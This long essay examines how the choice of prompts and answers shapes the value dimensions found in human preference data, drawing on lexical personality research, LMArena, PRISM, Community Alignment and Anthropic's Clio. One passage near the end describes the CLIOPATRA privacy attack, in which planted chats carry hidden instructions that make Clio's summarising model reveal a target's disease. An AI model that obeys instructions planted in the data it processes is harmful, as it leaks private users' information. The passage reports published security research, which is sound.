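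Statistical analysis can account for the sampling of stimuli if there are enough of them. In the witness study, the sample size for a claim about age is 42 witnesses, not 294 participants. Wells and Windschitl recommend methods that treat both stimuli and people as samples. In 1973, Herbert Clark similarly complained that language researchers were testing a few words and then generalising to the whole language, as though those words were the only ones in it.

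### The dictionary as the universe of traits

Unlike Brunswik, personality researchers had a list of the whole population to sample from. The lexical approach assumes that people have invented words for the differences between people that matter to them, so the dictionary contains the important traits. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert extracted 17,953 English terms that describe people. Researchers usually cut this list to a manageable size, ask people to rate themselves or others on each word, and use factor analysis or a similar method to reduce the ratings to a few dimensions (Cutler and Condon, 2022, *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*).

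The best-known result is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and intellect (or openness). But nobody had people rate the whole list. About 300 students rated the largest set in use, which had 1,710 words. Most sets had only a few hundred words. One or two researchers typically decided which words to cut. They removed words that were obscure or ambiguous, that duplicated other words, or that praised or condemned a person more than they described one. The psychologist Jack Block criticized this practice as "prestructuring". *Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy*, a proposal for rebuilding the list of traits from individual questionnaire items, notes that he made this criticism of every major milestone in the history of the Big Five. Matrix sampling, which Synthetic Aperture Personality Assessment uses,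 avoids some of the cutting.

Saucier's finding that a wider range of words gave seven factors instead of five is the clearest evidence that inclusion rules matter. Fifteen judges had sorted the words by kind and the same adults rated all of them, so he could change the selection without changing anything else. The number of broad dimensions therefore depends partly on whether words like "attractive" count as descriptions of personality. HEXACO, a rival to the Big Five, adds a sixth dimension for honesty and humility. It draws on lexical studies in seven languages, so both the words and the populations differed from those in the early English studies, and the extra dimension can't be attributed to inclusion rules alone.

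Other researchers tried to make their selection representative. In *Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives*, Peabody (1987) found six factors, but the first three accounted for 70% of the total variance, and emotional stability was small and only partly distinct. Peabody and Goldberg then used 57 scales, each running between two opposite traits, to represent common trait words. All seven data sets they analysed produced some version of the Big Five. The three largest factors were very similar across data sets, and they could re-express these as one general good-versus-bad dimension and two descriptive ones. They also found that every factor shrank when the people described were all about equally well regarded. A study of values would likewise find smaller dimensions if it recruited raters who mostly thought alike, however good its prompts were.

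### Which components survive a change of words?

Cutler and Condon found a way to analyse far more words than people could rate. They gave a language model a sentence in which friends describe someone's personality with three adjectives, two left blank and one filled in, such as "kind". The model represents each blank as a list of 1,024 numbers, which depend on the adjective supplied. Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists for each adjective, then analysed the correlations between adjectives as if each of the 1,024 positions were a person who had rated them all. They compared the result with 899 sets of human ratings of the same 435 words.

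They measured agreement by congruence, which is 1 when two components have proportional loadings. The first three components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with those from the human ratings. These resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, but by the researchers' own standard only the first reached "fair similarity", which starts at 0.85. The fourth and fifth matched poorly. Changing the words, the sentence or the model had the following effects:

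| What changed | First three components | Fourth and fifth components |
|---|---|---|
| 83 words from a learner's dictionary | Nearly identical to those from the 435 words | Fourth nearly identical; fifth partly recovered (0.59) |
| 1,710 words | Much the same | Fourth much the same; fifth partly recovered (0.67) |
| 17,913 words (the 1936 list without duplicates) | Recovered | Fourth split between two components; fifth had no match |
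| Eight different sentences | Recovered with seven of them | Content varied from sentence to sentence |
| 18 language models | Large recent models matched the human ratings fairly well; some others did poorly | No model recovered neuroticism or intellect as a separate component |

The formula for the size of a dimension helps explain this pattern. A dimension that hundreds of words express will still appear with almost any reasonable selection of words. In the language-model data, only 7 of the 435 words had their highest loading on the fifth component, so a random fifth of the list would contain one or two of them. Researchers studying values may therefore find the broadest dimensions with a varied but fairly haphazard set of prompts, but they need to choose prompts deliberately for coverage to find the smaller ones.

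Cutler and Condon's data contain no people, so their results show that the similarities between word meanings are stable and resemble the correlations in human ratings. Similarities between prompts are less likely to resemble the correlations in raters' judgments. "Kind" and "generous" mean similar things, and people who are one tend to be the other. Two prompts about tipping will also have similar embeddings, as will two about grief, but the embeddings don't show whether raters who disagree about tipping also disagree about grief. When Cutler and Condon combined English words with their Spanish translations, the largest component separated the two languages. Embeddings of a multilingual set of prompts could have the same problem, so only labels can establish how people's values differ.

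### From word lists to prompt lists

*Item Selection as the Cause and Solution to Validity Problems in Psychology* (2026) criticizes psychologists for still choosing items informally and subjectively. It divides the task into three stages: defining the universe of items, building a pool that covers it, and selecting the final set. All three apply to prompts, but defining the universe is much harder for them.

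Because the dictionary is finite, Cutler and Condon could check a selection of 435 words against all 17,913, and anyone who suspects that the selection left out a trait can look for the missing words. Nobody can check a set of prompts this way, because people can always write new prompts. A researcher has to define the universe of prompts by a rule and then find a way to sample from it. The dictionary also lists each word once, however often people say it. Some prompts are far more common than others, so the researcher must decide whether a question that a million people ask should count for more than one that a hundred ask.

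Even for traits, the dictionary may be the wrong place to draw items from. *Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy* prefers phrases to single words, because many people don't know a word like "arbitrative" but would understand "Am often asked by friends and family to help resolve fights". Phrases, like prompts, have no complete list, so the proposal is to build a pool that is comprehensive rather than exhaustive and for researchers to keep adding to it as they notice gaps.

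For the second stage, the 2026 article recommends cumulative pools to ensure full coverage of the content. *Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy* explains why subdividing existing categories isn't enough. Most personality questionnaires get their narrower traits by splitting up the Big Five, which can't reveal a trait outside them. Similarly, a researcher who divides "relationships" and "health" into ever finer subtopics won't discover that she has no prompts about work. The proposal suggests asking experts what is missing, and keeping an item if people answer it consistently on different occasions and the other items don't already account for their answers. This is a good test for a new prompt too, but it isn't enough to establish a dimension. If one prompt divides raters in a way that no other does, the researcher needs several more on the same matter, with different wording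 and circumstances, to tell whether the split reflects a value difference or a peculiarity of that prompt.

In the third stage, researchers choose the final items, often with the help of an algorithm that searches for the best combination. The result depends on what "best" means. Psychologists have traditionally favoured internal consistency, the extent to which items correlate with one another, and the article's preprint argues that this produces redundant and narrow scales. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is:

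alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The five rewordings of the tipping question, which correlate at 0.6, have an alpha of 0.88. Twenty different office prompts, each with a loading of 0.3 on authority and a noise variance of 1, would have an alpha of only 0.64. Any two of them have a covariance of 0.09, and each has a total variance of 1.09, so they correlate at 0.09/1.09 = 0.08. Eighty-four such prompts would be needed to match the alpha of the five about tipping. A researcher who trims her pool by internal consistency would therefore keep the near-duplicates and discard the prompts that cover a broader difference in values.

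## Do today's preference datasets show their prompts and answers in the dimensions found in them?

Psychologists could check a selection of trait words against other selections from the same dictionary. Comparing preference datasets is less exact, because they differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the people who judged them. But researchers have described the contents of several large datasets without listing any values in advance. If people everywhere differed in the same few ways, and the prompts and answers didn't matter much, these descriptions should be similar.

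### Twenty-one preferences from one website

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories of preference capture more than 89% of the variation between individuals, and they compare this result to the Big Five personality traits. Their data came from Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for the one they prefer.

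The researchers started with 33,000 conversations and kept those that were in English, had only one turn and had a winner, which left 18,319 comparisons. For each comparison, they gave the language model GPT-4o the prompt, both answers and the vote, and asked for the most likely reasons behind the vote. GPT-4o produced short phrases such as "conciseness", each worded as a wish for more of something. Basic tidying left 4,469 different phrases. GPT-4o then grouped similar phrases in batches of fewer than 250, over several rounds, until 230 categories remained. The researchers dropped every category that appeared in fewer than 1% of the comparisons, which left 21.

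Clarity appeared in 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. Conciseness and relevance came next, at 15% each. Most comparisons had two categories, and the top three categories account for about 60% of all category assignments. None of the 21 categories is about religion, authority or any other moral or political disagreement. The closest is "diversity", at 3%, which covers acknowledging different perspectives but also offering a variety of options.

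The prompts probably explain much of this. GPT-4o labeled 37% of them as engineering, technology, computer science or AI, 2.9% as philosophy and 2.3% as politics. Vodrahalli and colleagues say the large share of technical subjects helps explain why clarity, accuracy and thoroughness lead. They also mention that some answers came from GPT-4 and others from much weaker models, so many visitors were presumably choosing between a good answer and a bad one. The instructions to GPT-4o narrowed the results further by asking for "stylistic" reasons, so it had to describe even a vote based on principle as a matter of style.

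The list depends even more on the mix of prompts because a preference had to appear in at least 1% of comparisons (183) to be included. A preference that came up only on political prompts would have had to appear in 44% of them. Humour was included at 1.4%. It was most common on prompts about arts and humanities, which made up 17% of the data, so it might have been excluded from a sample with far fewer of those. A different mix of prompts could also have brought some of the 209 excluded categories above the cut-off.

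It isn't clear what the 89% measures. The abstract describes it as a share of the variation across individuals, while the description of the method makes it a share of the 4,469 phrases. But the phrase counts listed for each category add up to 2,752, or 62% of them. Perhaps the 89% counts every mention of a phrase, so common phrases weigh more. Unless the abstract is right, the figure is a share of GPT-4o's explanations, not of the variance in anybody's votes.

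### Why one vote per comparison isn't enough

A more basic problem with the abstract's reading is that the analysis doesn't take into account who cast which vote. Suppose that 100 prompts each have a short answer and a long one, that one person votes on each prompt, and that the short answer wins 50 times. Half of all people might always prefer short answers and the other half long ones. Or everyone might want a short answer to the same 50 prompts and a long one to the rest. The votes would look the same in both cases. A second vote on each prompt, by a different person, would distinguish them, because two voters would agree about half the time in the first case and always in the second.

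The low-rank model has the same difficulty. If a column of the label matrix contains only one label, the item's average can match that label exactly, which leaves no variation for the rater's position to explain. Knowing that one person had voted on several prompts would help, but the analyst would also need a way to predict how other people would have voted on them.

The 21 categories therefore describe how the reasons for votes vary between comparisons, and an unknown part of this variation is between people. The breakdown by topic suggests that prompts account for much of the variation between comparisons. On prompts about computer science and AI, GPT-4o almost never gave humour or engagement as a reason. On prompts about arts and humanities, it gave them more often than usual, and gave accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness less often. These differences between topics may partly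 reflect differences between people, because the people who ask about code may not be the ones who ask for poems.

Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the 21 categories with 50 raters in the US, who each looked at 20 comparisons. The researchers told the raters that most people preferred one of the answers and asked them why. Raters could tick any of six options: the reason GPT-4o had given for that comparison, four reasons drawn at random from wider and wider pools, and "other". They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. From the 8.35% figure, the researchers conclude that the categories cover over 90% of "all real human preferences".

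That conclusion doesn't follow, because the raters were explaining somebody else's choice, which was attributed to "most people" but made by a single visitor. The options also included a reason written for that very comparison, so raters seldom needed to tick "other". The experiment does establish that GPT-4o's explanations are plausible, and the categories seem useful for describing answers. When the researchers trained two small models on the comparisons in each category, the models improved significantly on nearly 40% of the preferences, and training for conciseness shortened answers by about 60%.

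### What the answers allow people to express

Movva and colleagues begin with the answers and bring in the votes only at the end. Their method has three steps.

The researchers first turn each of the two answers into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one embedding from the other. For each dataset, they then train a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a code in which most entries are zero. The code has 32 entries, called features, and on average four of them are non-zero for a given pair. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of some property and negative if the second does. Because the network may use only a few features at a time, each one tends to capture a recognisable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.

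The second step names the features. A language model reads five pairs on which a feature has a large value and describes how the two answers differ. Another model then applies this description to 300 other pairs. If the second model's judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature.

Nobody's votes have played any part up to now. The named features are the dataset's measurable preferences, meaning the ways in which its paired answers differ, and so the only matters on which it can record a preference. The third step uses the votes in a regression for each feature:

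probability that answer A wins = S-curve of (constant + effect × feature + length effect × difference in length)

An expressed preference is a feature that predicts the votes. Movva and colleagues measure its strength by how much an answer's win rate changes when that answer has the feature and the other doesn't, with length held constant.

If a dataset contains no expressed preference about religion, the raters may not care about it, or the paired answers may never have differed on it. A researcher can check which explanation is possible by looking at the measurable preferences before paying for any labels.

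The features predict people's choices better than guessing does, but less well than the full text. Movva and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives the first answer a higher probability of winning in a pair where it won than in a pair where it lost, so guessing scores 0.5. On average over five datasets, the features scored 0.672, and a reward model that they trained on the full text scored 0.766. They treat the reward model's score as roughly the best that anyone could achieve on such noisy choices. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

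They also checked the features against explanations that Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The difference is large, though a third is a high rate of matching by chance.

The choice of method also affects which dimensions are found. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. Accuracy, which came third in the Chatbot Arena list of 21, was therefore unlikely to appear. The researchers also chose the number of features. With 32 features, the network found 24 distinct and well-described ones in Community Alignment, and with 128 it found 72, although across all the datasets the larger number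 didn't improve prediction. When the researchers used principal components of the same differences, only 4.9 of 32 got a description that passed the test, compared with 19.6 of the sparse features. Sparse features are much easier to name, but they are directions along which answers differ, and raters may not differ along them.

### Seven datasets, few preferences in common

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In the Reddit data, the answers are comments and upvotes take the place of labels. PKU-SafeRLHF is mainly about safety, and Tulu 3 is a mixture put together for training models. The features with the largest effects were:

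| Dataset | Raises the win rate most | Lowers the win rate most |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19 points) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
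| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity; no harmful advice (both +14) | Uncertain or evasive answers; going along with violent or illegal requests (both −14) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal answer (−34) |

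Preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting were consistent across datasets. Most of the others were specific to particular datasets. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers picked 12 fairly general features and had a language model mark them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but had the most negative effect of the 12 features in PRISM. A critical stance that stresses harms helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

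The results in the table depend on the prompts and answers people saw, so the table shouldn't be read as a comparison of seven groups of people. On LMArena, for example, a visitor who asks for an erotic story, and gets a story from one model and a refusal from the other, will naturally vote for the story. Movva and colleagues found that the refusal feature was strongest on such pairs, in which one answer correctly refuses and the other complies. The result reflects the preferences of people who make these requests on a site where some models comply, and can't show whether the same people would want an assistant to comply with somebody else.

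The refusal feature is also a good test of the canonical basis, since both analyses used votes from the same website. Movva and colleagues found the feature in 16% of pairs, and no other feature affected votes as much, but none of the basis's 21 categories is about refusing. The two teams used different releases of the data and filtered them differently, and some refusals may fall under "helpfulness" or "follows instructions". Still, a basis that lacks the strongest preference in a later sample from the same site is hard to call canonical. The refusal votes also affect training. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%).

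### The same instruction, different answers

PRISM and Community Alignment are the most instructive pair to compare because raters in both were told to start "values-guided" conversations with a language model, though in PRISM this was one of several kinds of conversation. Movva and colleagues report that the features found in the two datasets nevertheless have little in common. In PRISM, they are mostly about whether the model engages with a question at all. On topics such as abortion and religion, for example, the model gives substantive information in one answer and declines in the other. Answers in which the model declined to express an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points, and answers in which it asserted a definite opinion lost 8. In Community Alignment, the features are mostly about content. For example, one answer recommends a luxury option and the other a cheap one, or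 only one answer mentions the environment, tradition or community.

Movva and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how each project produced its answers. PRISM took them independently from 21 language models, which differed in style and in their readiness to answer. Community Alignment mostly asked a single model for several answers with diverse values, so the style stayed fairly constant while the content varied. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in their raters, prompts and dates, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. An experiment that changes the answers and keeps the prompts would be much stronger evidence, and the Community Alignment paper reports one.

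Zhang and colleagues began with a survey built on 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each prompt they prepared three answers, two at opposite ends of a known value dimension and one balanced between them, and added a fourth that Llama 3.3 had written without special instructions. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's two, which are traditional versus secular-rational values and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression (an emphasis on autonomy). The 15,000 participants were nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and chose among the four answers in their own languages.

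A participant scored 1 for each secular-rational answer, 0.5 for each balanced one and 0 for each traditional one, and their position on that dimension was the average. The other dimension was scored the same way. In every country, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. Some of this spread must be due to chance, because each participant judged only about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, or about seven for each if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would typically end up 0.15 from the midpoint on each dimension.

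Zhang and colleagues found that the two main dimensions of cultural variation in the World Values Survey didn't account for significant variation between countries on everyday prompts, although people within each country differed a great deal. A dimension can evidently separate countries on one set of questions and only individuals on another.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. A judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and picked the one closer to a given value. It was 80% to 91% accurate on the prepared answers, depending on the language and dimension. In English, all 21 models scored as almost entirely secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of the participants scored within the models' range, which the researchers defined as at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. This leaning was weaker in French, Italian and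 Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

This uniformity carries over into preference datasets. Developers usually get several answers by asking a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words (set by its temperature). Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, sets of four answers produced this way included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not steadily widen the range of values, since a model can word the same secular advice in many ways.

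### Keeping the prompts and changing the answers

Zhang and colleagues proposed negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model, in a single request, to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". Although the request doesn't name any values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models were already able to write such answers but seldom did so by default.

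To see whether this matters for learning preferences, the researchers built three datasets from the opening prompts of PRISM. One had answers that Llama 3.3 wrote independently of each other, one had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one had answers that Llama 3.3 wrote by negatively correlated sampling. A GPT-4o judge, rather than people, labelled all the pairs, always picking the answer closer to a chosen value, such as traditional. The researchers tried four methods of teaching this preference to two models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion. One method showed the model ten examples, and the other three retrained it. They measured success by the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge found the adapted model's answer closer to the chosen value than the original model's. A model that had learned nothing would win about half the time.

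Models retrained on either of the first two datasets did little better than chance, while those retrained on negatively correlated answers won around 70% to 90% of the time. They improved on all four values, including the secular-rational and self-expressive values that the models already favoured. Answers from one model worked much better than answers from 21 models.

The experiment isolates the effect of the answers because the prompts, judge and training methods stayed the same. On a test set of 120 pairs, the judge was 85.8% accurate on traditional versus secular values and 78.3% accurate on survival versus self-expression. It made the same kinds of error with all three datasets, so the contrast between them is convincing. The win rates themselves are harder to interpret because the same program set the target and scored the results. Since one consistent judge did all the labelling, the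 experiment shows that a preference can be learned from such answers, but not which differences would emerge among human raters.

Prompts about a dimension can't reveal it if their answers don't differ on it. PRISM encouraged its raters to raise contentious subjects, so its prompts cover those subjects better than most datasets' prompts do. But if every answer to a question about faith takes the same secular view, the prompt's loading on the faith dimension is zero. Suppose a study has 100 raters and 100 prompts about faith, and a prompt has a loading of 0.3 only if its answers include a traditional one. If 15% of the prompts have such an answer, the dimension has a size of 1.35, barely above the detection threshold of 1. If 60% do, its size is 5.4. An audit of the prompts' topics would give both samples the same mark because the prompts are identical.

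### Differences that the sampling introduces

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, the largest negative effect of any feature that wasn't about format. 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so they weren't especially hostile to environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. Someone who wanted ideas for a formal outfit was told to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to find a host that runs on renewable energy. Presumably, asking the model for diverse values led it to bring up the environment where nobody had asked about it.

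It is more accurate to say that people dislike irrelevant advice, much of which was green in this dataset, but an analyst who saw only the number might report that they dislike green advice. The features come from the answers alone, so each effect is an average over all the prompts in the dataset. Suppose mentioning sustainability loses an answer 40 points when it is irrelevant and gains it 10 points when it is relevant. If it is irrelevant in 90% of the cases where it comes up, the average effect is −35 points. If it is irrelevant in half of them, the average is −15. Adding the prompt to the embedding improved prediction only slightly on average, but that doesn't rule out reversals on particular subjects.

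Negatively correlated sampling also depends on the model for which values count as diverse, so a value the model doesn't associate with diversity will be missing from the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two dimensions chosen beforehand. The features of Community Alignment include sustainability, technology, community, mindfulness and respect for authority, which may partly reflect what Llama associates with the phrase "diverse values".

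### Do the raters differ, or only the datasets?

Everything so far concerns the average vote, but Community Alignment also records who cast each vote. Many of its raters judged enough pairs for Movva and colleagues to estimate how much a feature's effect varies from person to person. They modeled each rater's effect as a draw from a bell curve and estimated the curve's mean and standard deviation.

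Although the dataset was designed to bring out values, raters differed most over whether an answer used prose or a list. On a scale where 0 is indifference, this feature had a mean effect of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, and the researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22.

Some of the features just below it look more like values. Offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details had a mean effect of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which implies that about 11% of raters prefer such answers. This effect varied with raters' politics more clearly than any other feature's did. The effect of recommending traditional and cautious choices that respect authority varied by country. At the other extreme, raters hardly differed over whether an answer talked about food or outdoor activities. These results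 come much closer to a normative dimension than a list of popular qualities does, but the researchers examined each feature separately and didn't test whether the same people take the same side on several.

Adjusting a prediction model to each rater's taste for prose or lists improved its accuracy on that rater's other choices only slightly, by at most 1.1%, reached after 16 conversations. This roughly agrees with the result of Eldagla and colleagues, who allowed for personal deviations on the same dataset and found no reliable improvement.

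A rater's measured taste may also reflect what that rater asked. Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment separately from their survey, from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. In the first turn of a conversation, the annotator chose among three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary answer from Llama. Some opening prompts came from a fixed list so that many people would judge the same item. Annotators wrote the other opening prompts, to bring the data closer to real use, and all prompts from the second turn on. The regression adjusts for length but not for the prompt, so if one annotator mostly asks for help with letters and another mostly asks for itineraries, the first may seem to like prose and the second lists, even if they would agree about any given letter or itinerary.

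The shared prompts avoid this confusion because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas every prompt in PRISM and HH-RLHF has one annotator. But shared prompts cover only the subjects the designers chose, and they account for at most half of the comparisons, since every conversation has at least two turns. The annotators' own prompts cover subjects the designers might not have thought of, but only one person judged each prompt, so an unusual choice could be due to either the person or the prompt.

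## What is the universe of prompts, and can user logs stand for it?

The size of a dimension depends on the mix of prompts, so judging which mix is better requires defining which prompts a study is about and how much each one counts. Psychologists who sampled trait words could start from a dictionary. The closest equivalent for prompts is a log of what people have typed into a chat assistant. But a log only records what people asked one product during one period, and a researcher may want to draw conclusions about a different set of prompts.

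### Three ways to count the same prompts

The most obvious way to weight prompts is by how often people send them. A company needs these weights if it wants to know how often its assistant will give users answers they object to on principle. With these weights, the researcher also doesn't have to judge which prompts matter. But requests to shorten an email may then far outweigh the few questions on which people differ most.

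Alternatively, every kind of prompt can count equally, however common it is. This suits a search for dimensions, because a difference that appears only in questions about inheritance is as likely to turn up as one that appears in emails. The result also changes less when people's habits change. However, someone has to decide what counts as one kind, and dividing a subject more finely gives it more weight.

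The argument for weighting prompts by what is at stake is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Bad advice about stopping a heart medicine can kill someone, while a bad packing list usually causes only a minor inconvenience. But people's values affect how much they think is at stake. A parent who believes baptism affects a child's soul may see more at stake in a question about it than a parent who is mainly concerned with the catering.

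Suppose a log contains six kinds of prompt, each with a loading of 0.3 on a single dimension. Besides faith and authority, these raters differ on initiative, meaning whether an assistant should do only what the user asked or also suggest other things. The last column is an invented guess at how much one prompt matters compared with a request to edit text.

| Kind of prompt | Dimension | Share of log | Stakes per prompt |
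|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a text | Initiative | 60% | 1 |
| Planning a trip | Initiative | 25% | 1 |
| Coping with a death | Faith | 5% | 5 |
| Planning a wedding | Faith | 4% | 2 |
| Choosing a religious or secular school | Faith | 4% | 5 |
| Stopping a prescribed medicine | Authority | 2% | 100 |

If a researcher draws 100 prompts in proportion to each set of weights, the dimensions have these sizes:

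| Weighting | Initiative | Faith | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 7.65 | 1.17 | 0.18 |
| Every kind equally | 3.00 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| Frequency × stakes | 2.26 | 1.41 | 5.33 |

Each weighting puts a different dimension first. With 100 raters the detection threshold is 1, so the frequency-weighted sample doesn't reveal the authority dimension. The other rankings change easily. If a medicine question counted 40 times as much as an editing request instead of 100 times, initiative would come first in the last row. If the researcher treated the three kinds of prompt about faith as one kind, "family life", initiative would come first in the middle row.

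She can use different weights for finding dimensions and for ranking them. She can draw equally from every kind of prompt, which brings all three dimensions above the threshold, and then reweight the prompts by their inclusion probabilities to estimate how large each dimension is in everyday use. To reweight them, she needs to know how common each kind is, and logs are the only direct evidence of this.

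### Turning private conversations into a frame

The companies with the largest logs can't simply publish them, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, employers and marriages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic studies the logs of its assistant Claude without anyone reading the conversations. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Another model then turns each answer, called a facet, into an embedding.

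The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It places that many centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary. Clio then uses more clustering and prompting to group the thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. To protect privacy, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes summaries that still contain private information.

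On 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics were known, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It probably does somewhat worse on real conversations, which are messier than chats generated from a list of categories.

Clio's output amounts to a list of strata and their sizes, without prompts, so an outside researcher has to find or write some for each stratum. The strata also depend on which facet of the conversations is used to group them. If the facet is the task the user wanted done, an email asking a priest about a funeral and an email asking a landlord about a boiler may land in the same cluster.

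In 2026 three outside research groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to run their own studies on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the groups first tested their questions on a public log, where they could check the results against the conversations. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the model will give an answer for every conversation if the question requires one, even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. A stratum called "users seeking moral permission" could therefore consist largely of guesses.

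In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) present what they describe as the first privacy attack on such systems. They ran it on a local copy of Clio, with synthetic medical chats as targets. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. He writes chats that mention these details so that k-means puts them in the same cluster as the person's own chat. He plants one chat fewer than the minimum cluster size, so the cluster survives only if the target chat joins it. Instructions hidden in the planted chats tell the first model not to reword them and the summarising model to reveal the disease. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats and was almost never wrong when it named a disease.

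These tests always included the target's chat and all the planted ones in the data. In a real attack, random sampling would have to pick those chats from a huge volume of traffic. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, partly because it publishes the sampling dates only after a study. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London examine the released clusters for two weeks, and they couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers who plant conversations, though they accept that an attack might take millions of planted conversations. Their results are a good reason not to publish very fine clusters, though they don't show that any real user's data leaked.

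Protecting privacy makes the frame worse at capturing rare subjects. The Imperial College team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. The higher minimum will remove more of the small clusters.

### Two public logs

Researchers who need real prompts often use WildChat or LMArena. WildChat contains conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. LMArena, the voting site from which Vodrahalli and colleagues drew their 21 categories of preference, also produced LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PRISM Alignment Project* that none of these datasets includes information about the users.

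When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in both, as it did on Claude. Otherwise the logs differed markedly. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what a model could or would do, as one would expect from a site where people go to compare models. Someone testing a model may ask about euthanasia only to see whether it refuses.

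How a log is biased depends on the universe it is supposed to represent. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) says that WildChat overrepresents technical users, because its users chose an unusual interface, while Anthropic says that it leans towards casual and creative use. Both could be right, since the first comparison is with ChatGPT's users in general and the second is with Claude's.

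A sample that combines several platforms can still be unbalanced. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations from five platforms, but in one of its analyses, 101,989 conversations came from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

### What people ask, and how often it calls for judgement

Company reports and donated histories give a fairly consistent picture of how people use ChatGPT. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives shares for June 2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories and sorted the conversations into OpenAI's categories. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* classifies conversations with Claude by what they produced, so its figures aren't directly comparable.

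| Log | Period | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | June 2025 | Practical guidance 29%, seeking information 24%, writing 24% |
| 202,590 donated ChatGPT conversations | December 2022 to February 2026 | Practical guidance 28.8%, seeking information 22.0%, writing 21.5%, technical help 8.5% |
| Claude chat and Cowork conversations | Spring 2026 | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |

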